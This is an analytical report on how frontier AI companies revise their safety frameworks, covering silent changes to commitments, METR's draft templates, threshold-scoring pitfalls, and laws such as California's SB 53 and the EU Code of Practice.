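Zhu's statistics offer only modest support for lists. The strict rate was 70% for revisions that companies explained in prose and 61% for those with itemised accounts, but with only eight revisions the difference could easily be chance. The rate fell as the number of items rose (rank correlation −0.58) and was less closely related to the account's length (−0.24). Google DeepMind's 2026 account, which had six items in 358 words, had the lowest strict rate, 48%. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had three items in more than 14,000 words and a rate of 67%. However, the correlation with the number of items shrinks to −0.13 after dividing that number by the number of changes the items had to cover.

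Anthropic made five material changes to its policy between versions 3.0 and 3.1, and a redline of the revision marks all five. A reader who had only Anthropic's two published written accounts of the revision would have missed two of the changes by the strict standard. However, the redline doesn't show which of its 15 blocks of edits matter, and six of them are editorial. Anthropic never stated the direction of two of the five material changes.

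### How far to trust the coding

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding. Zhu then judged 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45 and changing one. Next, Claude coded all the rows three more times without seeing the earlier answers. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any of these runs differed from the existing codes, and fresh copies of the model coded the same rows blind.

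Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two models scored 0.92 on what had happened to each commitment, but only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced it, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced, and the strict rate depends on that distinction. The strict rates in this sample were 52% and 55% under the two models' codes, compared with 58% under Zhu's.

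The lenient rate looks less secure. It fell from 53% to 30% during the re-examination, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell mostly because Zhu came to treat many vague entries as partial announcements, and other readers could reasonably classify those entries differently. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them is better supported, since the share was also above three-quarters in the other two models' results for their sample.

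No human coded the rows independently of Zhu, who also wrote the codebook. All the other coders were versions of Claude, and Anthropic's revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. A human coder, or a model from another company, would be a better check.

### Anthropic's policy from version 1.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic's first policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. A year later, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and reported several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and in one domain the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy called for.

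Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in October 2024, extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained both changes in its change log, so readers could see that it was relaxing rules it had just failed to meet.

The log was less clear about pausing. Zhu calls the change to the pause commitment a silent weakening, because the comparable passage in version 2.0 requires Anthropic to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" when it can't put safeguards in place immediately. That reading is disputable, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also included a commitment to pause training if a model in progress needed stronger security than the company had.

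Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it added thresholds and dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that this level's security had to stop.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, removed the unilateral pause commitments. Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so these tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company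 to achieve. Anthropic gave the example of security against the most capable state attackers, which the research institute RAND judged "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

The remaining promises are conditional. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delay development or deployment as needed in two situations. In one, it has a clear lead over every competitor in building a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. In the other, all the relevant competitors can make such a case and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Both conditions depend on what Anthropic knows about other companies, so outsiders can't easily check them. In exchange, version 3.0 introduced public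 safety goals and risk reports every three to six months, with external review in some cases.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't match them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when it would be dangerous. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

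The central change was hard to miss, but Zhu found that 58 of the 86 material changes in version 3.0 were silent by the strict standard, and 27 even by the lenient one. For example, Anthropic never mentioned that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It published a redline for version 2.2 and for all four revisions after 3.0, but not for 3.0 itself.

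Since then, Anthropic has twice rewritten its threshold for automated research, which now requires AI to double the pace of progress in AI capabilities. The latest wording took effect on 8 July 2026, and version 3.4 was still current on 2 December. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed their early-warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors five days later that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Checking that decision requires knowing which wording applied on which date.

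At the end of November, Amodei disclosed a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model. Constantin (2026) reported the delay in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, along with a move of more than 100 staff to safety work. So a company can slow down after removing its promise to pause, but without a firm promise, outsiders have little basis for objecting if it doesn't slow down.

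### xAI's changes in 2025

xAI published a draft framework on 10 February 2025 and a second draft ten days later. The finished version followed on 20 August. Between the second draft and the August version, xAI made 34 material changes to a document that had contained 42 commitments. It weakened or removed 17, strengthened 10 and added 7. One of the weakenings concerned tests of its safeguards by outside experts. xAI had committed to external testing in February, but the August text no longer required the testers to come from outside the company.

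xAI gave no account of any of this, and a reader would have had to compare the two documents line by line to find the improvements as well as the losses. Two days after publishing the August version, xAI replaced the file under the same date. The new copy no longer included "AISI", an abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, among the organisations that had helped identify topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu didn't count this edit as material, but someone citing the document could have been quoting either text.

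xAI continued in the same way. In June 2026 it dropped its MASK limit on dishonesty, which outsiders could have tested, in favour of a general criterion for acceptable risk.

The silent revision rate excludes xAI's 88 material changes across four revisions because the company published no accounts of its changes. Treating them as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. The rate therefore leaves out a company that explains nothing, even though companies that explain their changes badly score poorly on it.

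### What a standard change log would solve

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Californian and European rules already call for some explanation of revisions, but not for such a list. Companies could adopt a common format for the list while keeping their bespoke frameworks, because they wouldn't have to agree on any threshold or safeguard.

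Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a partial working model for recording changes to commitments. It keeps the original wording and dates of goals that the company has completed or changed. One goal, for an internal method of finding jailbreaks, dates from 19 February 2026 and had a deadline of 1 January 2027. Anthropic recorded that it completed the goal on 6 October and removed it from the current list on 19 October. A similar entry for a commitment would need the old and new wording, the direction of the change and the date it took effect.

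Such a log would deal with silent revisions directly. It would also help with commitments that move elsewhere, since six of the eight relocations Zhu found were silent by the strict standard. If companies had to log every replaced file, readers would have learned of an edit Meta made in March 2025, which kept the version number but narrowed the framework's scope from models that match or exceed the current frontier to only those that exceed it. Auditors would know which promise was in force at the time of a decision, and researchers could tell when their scores had gone out of date.

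The change log would have to come with an archive of earlier versions. Anthropic's compliance document has an itemised change log covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the entries against the texts.

Companies would also have to decide which changes are material, and they have a reason to call a weakening a clarification. Anthropic described the two main changes in version 3.1 as minor, but Zhu counted four weakened commitments in that revision. Publishing a redline next to the list would let readers check such judgements. For a complete rewrite like version 3.0, though, a redline would be mostly deleted and inserted pages, so readers would need a list of the old commitments that states what happened to each.

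Numbered commitments would make it much easier for readers to follow one company's promises from version to version. A template with standard clauses would supply the numbers, but a company could also number the commitments in its own document. Readers still couldn't compare Amazon's threshold for biological weapons with OpenAI's, because the two companies define their thresholds differently.

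## Draft templates written for AI companies

METR has written two draft frameworks that a company can copy and fill in, one for developers whose models are still behind the frontier and one for frontier developers that have to satisfy European and Californian rules. Both have a place for a change log. METR says the drafts are "illustrative only" and "do not represent recommendations", and offers to talk to any frontier company working on a policy.

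### A policy for companies behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which is undated but cites work from December 2024, lets a company start with cheap tests and put off the expensive ones until its models are more capable. In the first stage, the company treats a model as safe to develop and release, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, if it meets three conditions:

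- it scores below set figures on tests of general ability, such as exam questions, mathematics and programming;
- it scores below set figures on tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research;
- the company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR names example tests but leaves the score limits blank. Exceeding any one limit starts the second stage. The company also forecasts how much more computing power would take its models over the limits, and gives an outside auditor its scores and forecasts every three to six months.

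A higher number in one of these blanks makes the policy weaker, and a company that wrote 99% in all of them might never leave the first stage. The text around the blanks gives some protection, because a company that uses it declares that its limits are well below the scores of human experts and leading models. METR prints those scores beside the blanks, so a reader could see if the declaration was false.

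In the second stage, the company looks for tasks that a model would have to be able to do before it could be dangerous, and tests whether the model still fails them after a serious effort to make it succeed, which can include training it to attempt harmful tasks. The company repeats this every six months, and also for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) of the last one it evaluated.

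The halting rule covers both training and release. Before training a leading model further, the company writes a safety case for the next step, which a committee and an outside organisation must approve. The company halts any development that goes beyond what they approved. It doesn't deploy a model until it has confirmed that its security is adequate for the model's abilities. If it can't confirm this within four weeks of starting the evaluation, it halts further frontier development until it can. These terms are firmer than the "may" and "if deemed necessary" in many bespoke frameworks, but the template leaves the names of the committee and the outside organisation blank, so a company could choose lenient ones.

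METR's audit clause is fully worded and requires an external organisation to audit the company's compliance every year. The clause doesn't require anyone to publish the findings, so a company could comply with it without outsiders learning whether it had broken the rest of the policy. METR also warns that the second stage may be inadequate for companies with the most advanced models and suggests making it considerably more detailed.

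### Two companies that both write 50%

One of the blanks is for ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures. Suppose two companies both enter 50%. Company A has its model answer each question once. Company B has its model answer each question 32 times and counts only the most common answer, a method called consensus@32. The draft allows both, because it permits consensus scoring "where appropriate".

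Suppose both companies test the same model on 100 four-option questions. A single answer from the model is nearly always right on some questions, right half the time on others, and always wrong on the rest.

| Questions | Chance that a single answer is right | Company A's expected marks | Company B's expected marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 easy | 90% | 27 | 30 |
| 40 middling | 50%, with wrong answers spread evenly | 20 | About 39 |
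| 30 hard | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | | 47 | About 69 |

On a question of medium difficulty, the right answer comes up about 16 times in 32 and each wrong answer about five times, so the right answer nearly always wins the vote. Company A records 47% and stays in the first stage, while Company B records 69% and has to begin full testing. Company B's policy is therefore much stricter, even though the two companies' entries are identical.

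No fixed conversion would solve this, because the gap depends on how many questions are in the middling group, and consensus can even lower a score if the model usually prefers a particular wrong answer. The reference scores printed beside the blanks could also mislead Company A. GPT-4o's 57.4% on ProtocolQA makes 50% look comfortably lower, but 57.4% is a consensus score, and GPT-4o might have scored less than 50% with single attempts. The model scores for BioLP-Bench, another test about laboratory procedures, come from single attempts.

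A more useful blank would ask for these details alongside the threshold:

- the version of the test, the questions used and the answer format;
- the number of attempts and the rule for turning them into one score;
- the prompts and tools the model had, and whether it could reason step by step;
- whether safety training or filters were active, since a model that refuses a question gets no mark for it;
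- the margin of error, which for Company A's 47% would be about ten points either way.

From these fields, readers could see that the two entries mean different things, but they still couldn't tell how Company A's model would do under Company B's method. To make the entries comparable, the template would have to require every company either to use the same method or to report its threshold and results under both.

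### How the reference scores aged

METR took its reference scores from models of 2024, and they were moving before the year was over:

| Test | GPT-4o | Later OpenAI model of 2024 | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 57.4% | 73.1% (o1-preview) | 79% |
| BioLP-Bench | 20% | 33% (o1) | 38.4% |

On both tests, the later model closed more than 70% of the gap between GPT-4o and the experts. Both later scores come from models with safety measures, so the underlying ability may have been higher.

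Whether a fixed limit should change over time depends on its purpose. A limit on dangerous ability can reasonably stay the same, because a model that helps with a weapon is no less dangerous once its rivals can do so too. The limits on general ability are meant to identify models that are behind the frontier, and METR tied them to the frontier of early 2024. A company that kept those figures would now have to run full tests on models far behind the current leaders. That would be cautious, but it would remove the low-cost stage that makes the draft attractive to small developers. The company could raise the figures through the draft's update process, but it would need some way to show that it wasn't doing so just to spare its next model full testing.

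The April 2025 version of METR's other draft covers models that could match the leading models of the top 5 to 15 AI companies, rather than models that reach a fixed score. This definition stays current as models improve, but readers need to know what those companies' models can do to apply it.

### A draft for companies with legal duties

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which first appeared in April, follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR released it under a Creative Commons Zero licence, which puts the text in the public domain, so a company can copy or change it without permission or credit. The April version was available in English, French and simplified Chinese. METR listed only one set of files for each of the August and November 2025 versions.

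METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025) is built around risk tiers, which are levels of ability that each come with safeguards. A model reaches the tier for chemical and biological weapons if it can give expert-level guidance that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Before releasing such a model, the company would set up identity checks for users seeking access to its advanced abilities in chemistry and biology, and verify that thousands of hours of attempted attacks hadn't produced a universal jailbreak. Square brackets mark choices and warnings for the company. In one bracketed note, METR invites developers to adopt different tiers and safeguards, and warns that the sample safeguards "may not actually be sufficient for their risk tier".

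The two drafts divide up as follows. "Fixed" passages are those for which METR supplied complete wording, though companies can still rewrite them.

| | Pre-frontier draft | Example framework, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Two stages, halting rule, yearly audit | No development, release or use while a risk is unacceptable; at least one tier beyond current abilities |
| Suggested | Which tests to use, safeguards for each danger, interval between reports to the auditor | Tiers and safeguards for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control; example tests and scenarios |
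| Blank | Every threshold score, definitions of dangerous abilities, people responsible, auditor | Tier for harmful manipulation, forecasts of when models will reach higher tiers, reasons for the chosen testing points |

METR left the tier for harmful manipulation blank but supplied safeguards to go with it, such as publishing the instructions given to the model. If a company left the tier empty, nothing would trigger those safeguards. The rule against proceeding when a risk is unacceptable has a similar weakness, because the company decides what counts as acceptable. METR mentions possible methods for deciding this in its notes, including a yearly limit on the probability that a model helps someone damage critical infrastructure, but doesn't choose one.

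METR changed the sample tiers considerably over seven months. The security levels in the table come from a RAND scale. Level 3 is meant to stop most malicious attackers, and level 4 is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state hacking groups.

| | April 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Attacks typical of a nation-state, at no more than the cost of human experts | Half of attempts succeed at challenges that take an expert 8 hours | The same, plus a second tier at 40 hours |
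| Automated AI research | About double the growth of effective compute, or replacing entry-level researchers | Half of attempts succeed at projects that take experts 8 hours, or researchers work over twice as fast | The same, but 40 hours |
| Security for the AI research tier | Level 4 or higher | Level 3 or higher | Level 4 or higher |

In August, METR also replaced suggested sums such as "$10B+" in its disaster scenarios with the blank "$X billion". The November version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) added provisions for California's SB 53 and a key showing which passages come from which legal source. It also added independent assurance of security for the weapons tier and a list of signs that a model might be able to sabotage its developer.

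The disclaimer also became blunter. In April, METR wrote only that the draft didn't represent its view of an ideal framework. By November, it said it didn't believe the draft was state of the art or reduced risk to acceptable levels. According to the draft's key, the EU code calls for a state-of-the-art framework. If METR is right about its draft, a company that only filled in the blanks would therefore fall short of the code.

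### Whether any company used the drafts

The second draft appeared in April 2025, too late to shape the first frameworks of the twelve companies on METR's list, because all of them already had one. The pre-frontier draft could have helped the seven companies that published theirs in February 2025, if it was out in time.

The template uses terms that would be easy to recognise in another document, such as "Pre-Hazard Thresholds" and the strange phrase "nontechnical expert". Neither appears in the thresholds that METR and the Frontier Model Forum quote from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, four of the seven companies. Microsoft, for example, considers "marginal capability uplift", and Meta looks for "net new" outcomes. The quoted thresholds therefore provide no evidence that these companies used the template.

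This null result is weak because the test covers a few clauses and would miss a company that borrowed the structure but rewrote the sentences. The public-domain licence also means companies have no duty to acknowledge the second draft. Even shared wording would be hard to interpret, because METR based that draft partly on the companies' existing policies. A better test would compare the draft's three versions with the full text of the frameworks and compliance documents that companies have published or revised since.

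The later documents whose origins are known were not based on these drafts. SaferAI's founder, Campos, says in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that SaferAI co-wrote G42's framework. Anthropic says much of its compliance framework for the Californian act evolved from practices it has followed for years. The clearest reuse of METR's language is in a research paper, where Pistillo adapted a model clause METR suggested in 2024.

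### Common parts instead of a common document

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposed standardising what triggers a company's safeguards and leaving the company to write the rest. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, objected that reasonable observers can disagree about whether a model has crossed thresholds such as "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. Pistillo proposed replacing these thresholds with a shared list of precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model must have before it can do the dangerous thing. Companies could agree on a first list through the Frontier Model Forum, and standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) could then refine it. Each framework would refer to the list instead of defining its own thresholds.

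In the other half of the proposal, a company would commit to writing safety cases at set points, such as before further development and before internal or external release. If a model had one of the listed skills and the company couldn't show that the model was safe, the company would pause.

Pistillo considers the objections that nobody understands AI capabilities well enough to write such a list and that an ISO standard usually takes about three years. He suggests starting with the parts experts already agree on and using a quicker forum first, as a consortium did with SERT, a standard that ISO later took up. Pistillo also cites an estimate that companies have less than a 20% chance of producing safety cases that give high assurance, and suggests adding the safety case commitment only once companies have published their first.

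If a precursor skill really is necessary for some danger, a model that lacks the skill can't be dangerous in that way. The pre-frontier draft relies on the same reasoning in its full evaluation. But a model that has the skill may or may not be dangerous, and Anthropic ran into this problem with its quick biology tests once its models could pass them. A shared list of precursors would probably make early warnings easier to compare without settling the harder decisions that follow them.

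The Frontier Model Forum has taken a less prescriptive approach. It published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* in November 2024, when only a handful of companies had a framework, and *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* in 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The second brief found that capability thresholds were the most common kind, although capability is only an indirect proxy for risk. The Forum's *Publications* page lists five longer technical reports between April 2025 and February 2026, on capability assessments, thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessments and cyber risks.

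The June 2025 report on thresholds surveys members' practice and gives companies no text to fill in, but it identifies a field that a template would need, the baseline for comparison. This baseline may be fixed or may move with the tools already available. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline can put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals relax their safeguards, while a moving one can let risk increase gradually. For example, if a company accepts any model that adds less than two units of risk to what already exists, five successive models that each add one unit would all pass, though together they add five. Members use different baselines, and the forum leaves the choice open while noting that common practice would help. A template could at least require each company to state its baseline next to its threshold.

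### The case for and against using a template

Small developers have the most to gain from a template. Even without specialist advisers, they can get tests, safeguards and a halting rule from METR for free. The pre-frontier draft also delays the most expensive work, such as trials in which non-experts attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. Following the draft still costs money, since even a company in the first stage needs an outside auditor and a yearly audit.

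A template should also reduce omissions. For example, both of METR's drafts include a provision for elicitation, which five of the twelve companies left out. The gap that Stelling and colleagues found between the median framework and the peer ceiling suggests how much a company could gain, at least on paper, from a template that collected the best provisions.

The main danger of a template is that a company will adopt thresholds that nobody there has thought through. A company that copied the August draft would have adopted an eight-hour threshold for automated research. Three months later, METR changed it to 40 hours, which makes the trigger much harder to reach. The company's staff could judge whether to make the same change only if they had worked out why eight hours mattered.

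Copying also spreads mistakes. When METR raised the required security for that tier from level 3 to level 4, it kept the description of level 3, so the November text requires level 4 "to prevent theft of model weights by most malicious attackers". A company's security team should notice the mismatch, but a company that copied the sentence to save effort might not, and an auditor would then have to decide which standard it had promised to meet.

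Defenders of templates can reply that writing a bespoke document doesn't guarantee careful thought either. xAI, for example, wrote its own lax limit on dishonesty. METR's drafts also have several spaces where the company gives its reasons, including how it determined its thresholds and what assumptions lie behind its forecasts. A company could fill those spaces with stock phrases, but an outsider can question a stated reason more easily than a bare number.

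Copying a template is most dangerous where it supplies a finished threshold, and much less dangerous where it prescribes how to report a test or who must approve a decision. A company loses little by copying a rule that every score must be reported with the number of attempts. If the company leaves the threshold blank until its own staff can defend a figure, the template saves it less time, but readers can then ask those staff why they chose that figure.

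## Laws and joint pledges that set common contents

METR's drafts are optional, but laws in the European Union and some US states now require the largest AI developers to cover certain subjects in a safety framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and codes as they stood in June 2026. All nine contain the same four duties: a developer has to write a framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of its models and take steps to reduce them. They differ much more in which models and harms these duties cover.

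### What each instrument fixes

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice spells out these four broad duties in ten commitments. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, binds every company it covers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow its pattern.

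| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Published July 2025; the European Commission has been able to fine developers under the Act since August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027; Illinois had approved its bill by June 2026 |
| Required headings | Ten commitments, from identifying risks to reporting incidents | Ten subjects, from thresholds to internal governance | Similar to California's; Illinois adds a compulsory outside assessment |
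| Definitions | Four named systemic risks and a broad definition of a serious incident | A catastrophe kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage | The same figures as California |
| Thresholds | Company sets measurable tiers, including one its models have not reached | Company sets its own | Company sets its own |
| Revision duties | Yearly assessment and a change log | Yearly review; material changes published with a justification within 30 days | Regular review, generally yearly |
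| Publication | Full text to the EU's AI Office; public summary where needed to deal with risks | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions |
| Penalties | Under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | In New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 is close to a template with only headings. Its ten subjects include mitigations, outside assessors, model weight security and the risks of a company using its own models internally. The act defines which disasters count as catastrophic, but not how capable a model must be before safeguards apply, or what the safeguards are. One company could set its weapons threshold at a model that gives a beginner a 5% chance of success and another could set it at 50%, and both would comply because both have described a threshold for catastrophic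 risk.

The EU Code standardises more of the process. It requires a structured search for risks, under a rule that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) presents alongside the companies' own texts. Signatories must also assess the four risks that METR copied into its example framework: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A company whose framework resembled Cohere's would therefore have to add these weapons and loss of control. The Code is less definite about the level of protection it requires. The Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes its requirements that safety mitigations be "appropriate" and cybersecurity "adequate".

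The European rules also reach more companies. The AI Act's main safety duties start at 10^25 computing operations in training, while the Californian and New York laws start at 10^26 and apply in full only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Using public estimates, CSIS counted only three models above the American threshold in May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. The count of three is almost certainly too low, because it includes no Anthropic models and Anthropic has published a framework to comply with SB 53.

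Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. California and Illinois usually allow 15 days and New York 72 hours, but all three states require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU Code sets four deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Legislators have had the most trouble agreeing on outside assessment. California legislators added a requirement for an outside assessor to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York legislators dropped a similar requirement. SB 53 now requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties, and a company could comply by explaining that it rarely uses them. The EU Code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already judged safe enough or the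 company can't find qualified evaluators.

No regulator appears to have issued an official form for a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. European officials have written other forms, including ones for technical documentation and summaries of training data, so they could presumably write one for frameworks. For now, the nearest thing is METR's example, which METR warns "may not be fully adherent and compliant".

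The state laws may not last. In December 2025, the Trump administration created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 it recommended that Congress override them. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was still at an impasse in late September 2026.

### How a law can reward vague drafting

Under SB 53, California can fine a company for failing to follow its own framework. This gives outsiders accountability that the voluntary frameworks never had, but it also means that a company could be fined for breaking any precise promise it makes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the act sets no standard for how good the commitments must be. In its view, a company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant.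 A company could also drop a commitment whenever it liked by publishing an updated policy.

If a company's framework under SB 53 promised tests every three months, a three-day delay like Anthropic's in its first year could be a violation, but it would not be one if the company had promised only to test "regularly".

A company has less reason to use vague wording if a regulator can reject it. Suppose a company expects a 20% chance of missing a three-month deadline and would be fined $1 million for missing it. Promising to meet the deadline has an expected cost of $200,000, while promising to act "regularly" costs nothing. If a regulator had a 30% chance of rejecting "regularly" and imposing the same fine, the vague promise would have an expected cost of $300,000, and the precise one would be cheaper. SB 53 has no such check on quality. The European rules have something like it, because the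 AI Office can question whether a company's measures are adequate.

California's fines alone are probably too small to change much about how companies draft their commitments. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which the full duties begin, which is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Under the AI Act, the same company could be fined $300 million. However, a company may fear a public finding that it broke its safety promises much more than the fine, and its lawyers may prefer soft wording even when the expected fine is trivial.

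It is hard to tell from the documents so far whether the law has had this effect. Stelling and colleagues found many uses of "may" and "if deemed necessary" in frameworks from 2025, written before SB 53 was in force. Legal liability can't have been the only reason for that wording, although companies may have been preparing for laws they saw coming. Anthropic also lengthened its testing interval in 2024, soon after missing the shorter one, without any threat of a fine.

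xAI's record fits the argument better at first sight, since it dropped its measurable limit on dishonesty with SB 53 in force. But it had already weakened many commitments in 2025, so it may simply have carried on as before. A fairer test would compare the wording of the same companies' commitments before and after January 2026, and then do the same for companies outside California's law. Zhu's collection of versions could support the first comparison, but few companies outside the law have revised their frameworks often enough for the second.

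Defenders of SB 53 see it as a way of gathering evidence. According to Ziosi, the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. This answers part of the objection, because lawmakers who don't yet know which threshold is right may do better to learn from several. But they will learn little from frameworks that are too vague to check, so it matters how much detail the law requires.

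Americans for Responsible Innovation also warned that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It preferred the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025, which required companies to have reasonable protections and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York then moved its final text much closer to California's. Illinois's compulsory assessment addresses the lack of checks, but an assessor who has only the company's own text to work from can't make up for a weak promise in it.

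### Companies with two documents

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by writing a separate compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers cyber offence, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and it sets out capability tiers, mitigations, model weight security and incident response. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy, which reflects what it thinks best practices should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. OpenAI made a similar division between its Frontier Governance Framework and its Preparedness Framework.

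The argument for two documents is that a company can set more ambitious goals in a document it can't be fined for violating. Anthropic, for example, set a voluntary goal of having an internal method for finding jailbreaks and met it nearly three months early, but it couldn't have been sure of that when it set the date. If missing the date could have been a violation, its lawyers might have advised a later date or none.

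The drawback is that SB 53's penalties for breaking a framework probably don't cover the more ambitious promises. Anthropic's conditional promise to delay development is in its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's rule about halting at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework, and whether California could fine OpenAI for ignoring it probably depends on whether the Frontier Governance Framework repeats it. SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a lie about that risk in a voluntary policy could still be a violation.

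Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly removed its unilateral commitment to pause. Because the removal was open, SB 53 would probably have made little difference to it, even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's legal framework. The law might have mattered more for the smaller changes that Anthropic's account left out, because companies must publish a justification when they materially modify their frameworks.

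xAI, by contrast, replaced its old framework instead of writing a second document. So one company with two documents and another that replaced its old one both gave up notable promises in 2026, for reasons that may have had little to do with how many documents they kept. A better test would take each commitment in a company's voluntary policy and look for its counterpart in the compliance document. If most counterparts are as strong as the originals, the split costs outsiders little. If they are missing or softer, the company has kept its best promises where nobody can enforce them.

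Two documents also give readers more to keep track of. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, follows a concern about a model's abilities through thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and internal review to a published report. With two frameworks, a reader must work out which one governs each step. The companies could help by marking every commitment as legally binding or voluntary, and by keeping old versions of both texts online, which Anthropic has not done for its compliance document.

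### The text six companies signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the same two-page text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Duball calls the text the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the date, the signatories and the four points are the same, so both names almost certainly refer to one document.

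The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
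- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

All six already had bespoke frameworks. The accord adds a common minimum structure but creates no legal duties. It became known as "morally binding", a phrase reported in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Duball notes that nobody announced any way to enforce it.

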